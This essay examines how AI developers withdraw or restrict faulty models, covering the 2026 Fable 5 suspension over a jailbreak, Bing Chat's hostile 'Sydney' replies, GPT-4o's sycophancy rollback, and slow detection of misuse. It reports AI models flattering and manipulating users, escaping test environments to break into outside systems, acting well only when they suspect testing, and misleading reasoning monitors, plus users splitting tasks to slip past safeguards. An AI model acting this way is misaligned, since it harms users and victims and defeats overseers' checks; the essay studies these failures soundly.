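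People started relying on Fable 5 within three days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Politicians elsewhere in Europe argued that their countries should not depend on technology that a foreign government can switch off. Even so, the withdrawal was probably easy for most customers, because they had had little time to build products on the model and the models they had used the week before were still available.

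### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic had said Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. Officials believed Amazon had shown that ordinary customers could get past those safeguards and reach some of the dangerous abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

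Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the government was also worried about China. Officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models. It later tested the full report and found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how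 to exploit a vulnerability. Every model that Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, and that people defending computer systems need this kind of help from AI.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, but its tests are good evidence that this technique added little to what attackers could already do. They are weaker evidence about the government's broader worry that someone might find a better technique and unlock the rest of the model's abilities. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded Mythos's level. On that view, it doesn't matter that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because the abilities behind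 its safeguards are less dangerous.

That worry applied to Fable 5 from the day of its release. Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. If that risk was unacceptable, the time to object was before the launch, and Amazon's discovery changed little. The administration seems to have moved towards this position. The official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by the end of June the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

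The government may have had other reasons for acting. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models, though Sacks denied any connection. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos. The case is therefore hard to treat as a simple example of a developer correcting a fault that someone found.

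Uncertain evidence also reduces the value of rollback. In the two-period example, the developer never withdraws a safe model by mistake. Suppose instead it does so with probability f at the end of the first period and never restores the model. The expected value of release falls from 2 to 2 − 7f, so release is no longer worthwhile if f is above 2/7 (about 29%). A temporary suspension does less harm than a permanent withdrawal, but people still lose the use of a safe model while the developer and the government argue about it.

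### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by two days later the talks had ended without agreement. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June, the government approved it for a set of US organisations while Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Anthropic already knew who used Mythos 5, so it could restore access through an allowlist, which it could not do for a product open to the public.

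The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. Copilot customers also regained access that day, according to a GitHub post reproduced by TraeAI (2026), but access through the three big cloud platforms came later. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described relations between the company and the administration as a "fragile truce".

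The technical change was small. Tom's Hardware describes it as a single safety filter aimed at the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

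The 99% figure is for one technique, and attackers will look for others. Anthropic has not said how long training the classifier took, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from engineering rather than from testing and negotiation. The early deadlock suggests a good part of the delay came from disagreement over what would count as a sufficient repair.

Work done before launch probably made the repair faster. Anthropic already had classifiers on Fable 5 and an enlarged team working on them, so it only had to improve one part of the system. A developer that had saved money by releasing the model without classifiers would have had to build the whole system while its customers waited.

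A developer can't withdraw a model for weeks every time someone finds a weakness. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases, since every company's safeguards have some weaknesses. A developer would normally respond to a minor jailbreak by training a better classifier and leaving the model running, so it needs a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough for a stronger response.

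### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

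- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they ignore the other three scores and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

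Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would also score zero or close to zero for capability gain, and would hardly justify a withdrawal. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, but it does not commit to withdrawing a model at any severity level.

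Rating a jailbreak against other available tools makes sense for a single developer, because withdrawing one model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the rating falls as competitors release more capable models, even if the jailbroken model is just as useful to an attacker as before. A regulator concerned about the whole industry would need some other measure.

The scale also rates only techniques that someone has already discovered, but the government was worried partly about undiscovered ones. The draft does not specify who decides the score when a developer and a government disagree, as they did over Fable 5.

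## What happened when Bing Chat was restricted and GPT-4o was rolled back?

Nobody seriously disputed that Bing Chat had a fault in February 2023 or that GPT-4o had one in April 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI both acted without a government order and reduced the problem within days of admitting it. Microsoft kept the same model but limited the length of conversations, while OpenAI restored an earlier version.

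### Bing Chat's first ten days

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, adding a chatbot to its search engine. The chatbot used a model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Users had to join a waiting list. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that before the launch, researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built ways to measure them (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

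Within days, users were posting hostile and erratic answers from the chatbot. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) describes wrong answers about the current year and a reply to a journalist in which the chatbot claimed to feel "betrayed and angry". *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts the best-known conversation, in which the chatbot's replies to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, included claims that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him.

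On 15 February, Microsoft reviewed the first week in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. By then it was testing the product with selected people in more than 169 countries, and 71% of them had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up. Microsoft also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or respond to provocation in a tone its designers had not intended, but it thought most users would never see this.

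Two days later, another post in the series *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, starting at once. A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that Bing also stopped discussing itself, politely refusing when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

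Many users wanted longer conversations back, and some missed the chatbot's odd personality. Within five days, Microsoft raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. The company soon added a turn counter and a choice of tones, from "Precise" to "Creative". By 1 June, the limits were 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

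### Why shorter conversations helped

A chatbot like Bing produces each new answer from the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Microsoft said that in a long session the model can lose track of which question it is answering and sometimes copies the tone of the user's messages. Once a user has provoked one hostile reply, that reply becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, which makes another hostile reply more likely. Clearing the conversation after five turns removes this text before much of it builds up.

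The cap also made deliberate misuse harder. Popular Science notes that people had been getting past Bing's guardrails with a careful series of prompts, which is difficult to fit into five turns.

Microsoft told Prakash that 90% of chats had fewer than 15 messages, and it said when announcing the cap that about 1% had 50 or more. The sessions it was worried about, with at least 15 questions, therefore made up between 1% and 10% of chats. But the new limit was 5 turns, so it also ended many conversations that would probably have gone well. Microsoft could introduce the limit in a day because it didn't have to work out which users or topics were causing the trouble.

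Microsoft restricted Bing Chat rather than rolling it back. The same model kept answering, with whatever tendency to turn hostile it already had, but users had less opportunity to trigger it. Microsoft may not have had an earlier version to restore that lacked this fault.

### The complaints from 2022

Sydney was the code name of a chat feature that Microsoft had been testing in India since late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user there named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's public support forum. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found in this thread the same arguing and manipulation that users reported the following February. According to Mollman, the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen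 and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed".

Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, cites a similar complaint from 5 December. Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied on the forum didn't seem to know which product the users were talking about.

Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic, but they closely resemble the ones from February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. On 19 February, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year without a complaint of this kind. He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot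 on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *The new Bing and Edge*, a later Microsoft post, similarly argued that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate chats, and that the open preview was meant to find them. The Indian complaints partly support this, since they came from users rather than laboratory staff. But they came from a much smaller test, nearly three months before Microsoft capped the chats, so Microsoft didn't need to open the product to people in 169 countries to learn that it could produce hostile replies.

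The complaints were about an older model, so they did not prove that the new one would behave the same way, but they gave Microsoft a good reason to check. It could have paid a few dozen people to argue with the chatbot for an hour each, which would have cost very little compared with the launch.

### GPT-4o's April update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. OpenAI updated it regularly and expected the April change to be fairly subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's post-mortem, gives the sequence:

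- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts rolling out the update.
- Friday 25 April: the rollout is complete, and staff begin two days of monitoring.
- Sunday 27 April: it is clear that the model is not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the problem.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

The fault was sycophancy, which in a chatbot means pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. Users mocked it within hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. Another was advised to invest $30,000 in a gag product, according to VentureBeat (2025).

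Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists reports that GPT-4o endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication and supported plans for terrorism. OpenAI wrote that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI could change the system prompt in one night because it only had to edit text. It says this removed much of the negative impact. But Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, told users that system prompts are too blunt a tool for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully. To remove the update's effects on the model itself, OpenAI had to replace the model, which took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On 29 April, it announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that users were back on a version with "more balanced behavior".

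### How user ratings weakened the check on flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals that measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe. The balance between these signals shapes how the finished model behaves.

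For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed. The flattering answer wins whenever the primary signal's share is below two-thirds,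 so a modest change in the weighting can reverse the result.

User ratings were probably only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have made the model sycophantic, an effect that testing each change separately would not have revealed.

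### Why the review let the update through

OpenAI tested the finished combination before release. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts and no live users, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

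OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval, and the A/B test also relied partly on user approval, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both. A larger A/B test of the same kind would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured approval more precisely.

OpenAI had no deployment test that measured sycophancy, although its published model specification explicitly discouraged it. Most of the safety tests that could block a launch checked for direct harm by malicious users, but this update put ordinary users asking for advice at risk. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process.

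The last check was the judgement of experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before the model's public release.

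On either account, the company's metrics were good but its testers had doubts. It trusted the metrics over the testers and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was less sycophantic than the April update but still sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March one. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

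A developer choosing which version to restore may therefore have to accept some of the fault to keep other improvements. An older version of GPT-4o might have flattered people less, but it would have been worse for everyone who used ChatGPT for programming. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

The March and April versions of GPT-4o are useful to compare because they had the same fault to different degrees. Users ridiculed the April version, and OpenAI had withdrawn it by Tuesday. The March version had been the default for about a month without a comparable outcry, and OpenAI made it the default again. OpenAI knew about the problem by then, so this was partly a deliberate choice. Still, the comparison suggests that the speed of the April correction depended on how absurd the answers were.

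### How the two corrections compare

OpenAI acted faster than Microsoft, changing the system prompt two days after finishing the rollout and completing the rollback two days after that. Microsoft took ten days from launch to impose its cap, even though a cap is technically much simpler than replacing a model. It spent most of that time recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and imposed the cap two days after describing the fault publicly.

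In both cases, users and journalists drew wide attention to the fault, while the companies' summary figures were reassuring. Microsoft reported its 71% approval rate in the same post in which it admitted the trouble with long chats. OpenAI's test users preferred the version that it later had to remove. An average can look good when a fault affects few conversations, as at Microsoft, or when users like the faulty behavior, as at OpenAI. The posted screenshots were poor evidence of how common the bad answers were, but they showed clearly what was wrong.

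Neither correction fully repaired the model involved. Microsoft limited the length of conversations so that fewer would turn hostile, then raised the limit in steps while it worked on the model. By June the limit was 30 turns, twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so the model had probably improved, though the higher limit alone doesn't prove it. OpenAI withdrew its latest update to GPT-4o, but the version it restored had a milder form of the same problem.

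Better testing would probably have caught both faults. Microsoft needed to test the model in long, provocative conversations and have someone read the complaints from India. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy. Those questions mostly measure whether a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion, which is not quite the same as praising a terrible business plan, so they might have given only a partial warning. But the testers' doubts also suggested a problem, and that warning and those doubts together would have been hard to dismiss.

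### How far the cases support lighter precaution

Altman argued in February 2023 that releasing AI tools early, "while still somewhat broken", was critical to getting them right. Both cases partly support his argument. Microsoft and OpenAI learned things from public use that their tests had missed, and both could act on them quickly. Most affected users got a rude or fawning answer that did them little harm, although a few vulnerable users may have suffered lasting harm. If a company studied every change of tone for months before release, it would prevent some embarrassment but deprive its users of many improvements.

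The GPT-4o rollback did not help anyone who had already acted on a dangerous answer. If one in a million of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had done so, that would have been 500 people in a week, but nobody knows the real figure.

The two-period example shows how much rollback and mild harm each reduce the value of testing. There, an unsafe model did 40 units of harm per period, and a perfect, instant test was worth 12 before a reversible release. If the unsafe model does only 4 units of harm per period, the same test is worth 1.2 before a reversible release and 2.4 before a permanent one. Rollback therefore halves the test's value, while the milder harm reduces it tenfold. The main reason to test a personality update less thoroughly than a model that might help with cyberattacks is that the update can do less damage, which would be true even if nobody could roll it back.

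Even a test with a small benefit can be worth running if the benefit outweighs the money and time it takes. Testing for sycophancy would have cost little compared with training the update, and listening to the testers would only have delayed the release. These cases therefore give no reason to skip quick, inexpensive tests, even when a developer can undo a release within a day.

The two episodes also provide little evidence about faults that are harder to see. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered people more skilfully would produce fewer ridiculous screenshots and could do more damage before anyone complained. Altman limited his argument to current tools and added that "potentially scary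 ones" might not be far away.

OpenAI responded to the episode by promising more precaution before release. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

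## How long can a fault go unnoticed?

A developer can't roll back a model to remove a fault until someone notices the fault. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery two days after finishing the rollout, but other faults have gone unnoticed for months, even when the developer had a record of them on its own computers.

### Noticing, deciding and acting

If a fault does harm at a steady rate, the total before correction is simple to calculate:

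harm before correction = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a fault does 1 unit of harm per day, and the developer takes 180 days to notice it, 5 to decide what to do and 1 to roll back the model. The total harm is 186 units. An instant rollback would prevent only 1 of those units, while noticing the fault in half the time would prevent 90. If the developer noticed the fault after 90 days but took two weeks to roll back the model, the total would still fall to 109 units.

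Harm often grows as more people adopt a model. If the rate of harm doubles every month, just over half of the harm in the first six months comes in the last of them. A fast rollback then matters more, because an extra week of delay adds about 18% to the total, compared with about 4% at a steady rate. But noticing the fault a month earlier would still halve the harm.

In the two-period example, the developer discovers an unsafe model at the end of the first period. If the model could stay in use for ten periods and the developer needs n periods to discover the fault, release is worth 70 − 12n, which is positive only if the developer notices within five periods. A perfect, instant test before release is worth 12 if the developer would otherwise notice after one period, but 60 if it would take five. So when a fault takes a long time to notice, testing regains most of the value that rollback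 seemed to remove.

### What makes a fault visible

How long detection takes depends mainly on who comes across the fault and whether they have a reason to report it.

| Kind of fault | Example | What tends to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous to every user | GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 | Complaints and screenshots |
| Rare | Hostile replies in Bing's longest chats | A few complaints, searches of stored conversations |
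| Slow to build up | Students learning less because a chatbot does their work | Outside researchers who follow people for months or years |
| Hidden by a malicious user | Break-ins carried out with a model's help | Usage monitoring, tips from other companies, victims, police |
| Shown only in conditions that testers did not create | A model attacking a real company during a badly configured test | Reviews of old records, victims |

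If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. After release, a service with a million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily, but someone would still have to pick them out.

With slow harms, there may be no single bad conversation to find. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of job losses that gradually leave a critical industry more vulnerable. Malicious use may go unreported, because a criminal who gets useful help from a model has no reason to complain. In the scenario where software agents help to destabilise a small country, the developer learns of the campaign from the news after investigative journalists uncover it.

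### Misuse that developers found in their own traffic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Few of the cases include both a start date and a ban date, but several show roughly how long misuse went on. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a customer's API key, the code that gives software access to the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 organisations.

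The longest delays probably involved propaganda. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic removed the account no earlier than December, at least two months after the vote.

A fault that goes unnoticed for even a few days can leave enough time for a cyberattack. In one ShinyHunters break-in, the attackers stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

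Monitoring did catch some operations early. Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance vendor that was still piloting its system, and found no evidence that the vendor had reached later stages such as hacking people's devices. A developer can also see a propaganda campaign while its organisers are still planning it, before anything appears on social media. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful.

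Usage monitoring works best when a single conversation shows what the user is trying to do, so careful users spread their work across several. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets split the task across many sessions. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out why it had failed. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into small pieces.

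Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed a second account belonging to the perpetrator of the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it discovered the account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

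The published cases probably make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out misuse that nobody has found. Anthropic reports no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in this period, apart from one case of illicit distillation. These models' stronger safeguards may well explain this, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months, and some of the operations on older models ran for longer than that.

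### Faults that the tests did not provoke

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic checked its own records in response. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April (Willison, *30th July 2026*, 2026).

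The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which would have taken a person about 150,000 hours to review at one minute each. Claude reviewed them instead and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

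The models were told in the prompt to retrieve hidden information from a target machine and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. When it later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A fault can therefore be very common under one set of conditions and still go undetected through any number of tests that don't create those conditions.

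Anthropic runs these cybersecurity tests before release, so it probably already had the record of Mythos 5's attack when it released the model on 9 June, though it hadn't found it yet. The company says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models often consider that they may be under evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, testers get clean results despite the fault, and those results are weak evidence of how the model will treat customers. The detection lag then starts at release, however long the testing took.

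### Discovery and disclosure

OpenAI also found older incidents once it started looking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one of them, using documents released in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

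OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. It didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. The office of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard nine days after the email. Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and said officials had learned of it almost three months late (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

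The breach therefore went undiscovered for up to 54 days. After OpenAI discovered it, at least 29 days passed before Services Australia was told and at least 42 before the public was. OpenAI couldn't correct the model's behaviour until it discovered the breach. The agency didn't know to close the hole in its portal until OpenAI told it, and another attacker could also have found that hole. Rolling back a model doesn't close such a hole, so a developer that fixes its model promptly but doesn't tell the victim leaves the victim exposed.

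OpenAI later disclosed that a model had also taken unpublished fire statistics from a state agency in New South Wales. State officials believed this, too, had happened in June but heard about it only on 1 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

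The agents in these Australian incidents were internal, so OpenAI had no public release to roll back. But detection should have been easier than it is with customers, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, kept records of what they did and had no customer's privacy to protect. OpenAI still took weeks to find the Medicare breach, and it began looking because of a different incident.

### The painkiller Vioxx

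Medicine has more experience with products that do harm slowly. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999. In 2000, a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might have protected the heart, so it remained unclear whether Vioxx had caused the difference. In 2004, a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo found roughly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking Vioxx, a difference that emerged after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide that September.

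David Graham, a safety scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, and his colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. Spread evenly over the drug's 64 months on sale, that is about 1,400 to 2,200 cases a month. At that rate, withdrawing the drug a week earlier would have prevented a few hundred cases, and withdrawing it three years earlier more than 50,000.

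Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx could not tell whether the drug was responsible. Researchers had to compare large groups of people to find out. A teacher whose student writes poorly likewise cannot easily tell whether a chatbot is responsible.

The Vioxx case also shows that a company can recognize a fault gradually. Merck had a warning sign in 2000 but disputed what it meant. Similarly, Microsoft had complaints from India months before it restricted Bing Chat. A developer that waits for conclusive evidence may already have some evidence of the fault for most of the delay.

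### What an API provider can see

Developers could reply that they are much better placed than Merck to notice faults, because an API provider can record every request, while a drug company doesn't watch patients take its pills. This advantage is real, since Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar cases once it knew what to look for.

The advantage is greatest when the text of a conversation reveals the misuse, and much smaller when the harm happens elsewhere. Anthropic says it can't follow an influence operation once the campaign goes live, and it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happened next. Likewise, a complete record of who took Vioxx would not have revealed the danger unless somebody had combined it with records of heart attacks.

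Privacy limits how far back a developer can look. If the January incident had happened in a customer's session under Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable data, the transcript would probably have been gone by August. Keeping conversations for a year would help investigators. But it would also expose more data to theft, and many businesses would refuse to send confidential work to the model.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers may face more data than they can handle, and that monitoring has to avoid both missed cases and false alarms. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve serious misuse. A monitor that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations would raise 90 real alarms and about 100,000 false ones each day. Reviewers would have to check more than 1,000 flagged conversations to find each real case,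 and the monitor would still miss ten cases a day.

Resale hides the people behind the requests. Stolen keys are worse, because the attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. The activist who targeted political parties rotated stolen keys so that his traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic.

Better monitors can shorten the lag. When Anthropic tested its newest monitors on the behaviour from its own incidents, those that block dangerous actions as they happen caught it reliably. Those that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them too. To catch faults from the first day, developers have to build monitors and test them against such failures before release, so a developer that plans to rely on quick detection can't skip this precaution.

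## Which harms remain after the model is gone?

Withdrawing a model stops new answers but does not undo the effects of old ones. The remaining harm may be an injury or death, material that keeps circulating, an intrusion into other people's computers, or dangerous knowledge that someone has already received. People can repair some of this harm, but much of it is permanent.

### Injury and death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI began rolling out the flattering April update thirteen days after he died, so it played no part in his death.

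Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with others against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen cases, and The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The court found that the cases raise common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. This procedural finding doesn't settle whether ChatGPT caused any of the injuries.

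Families have kept suing. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. If they are right, the harm came from ordinary-looking medical advice, which a developer would find much harder to spot than absurd flattery.

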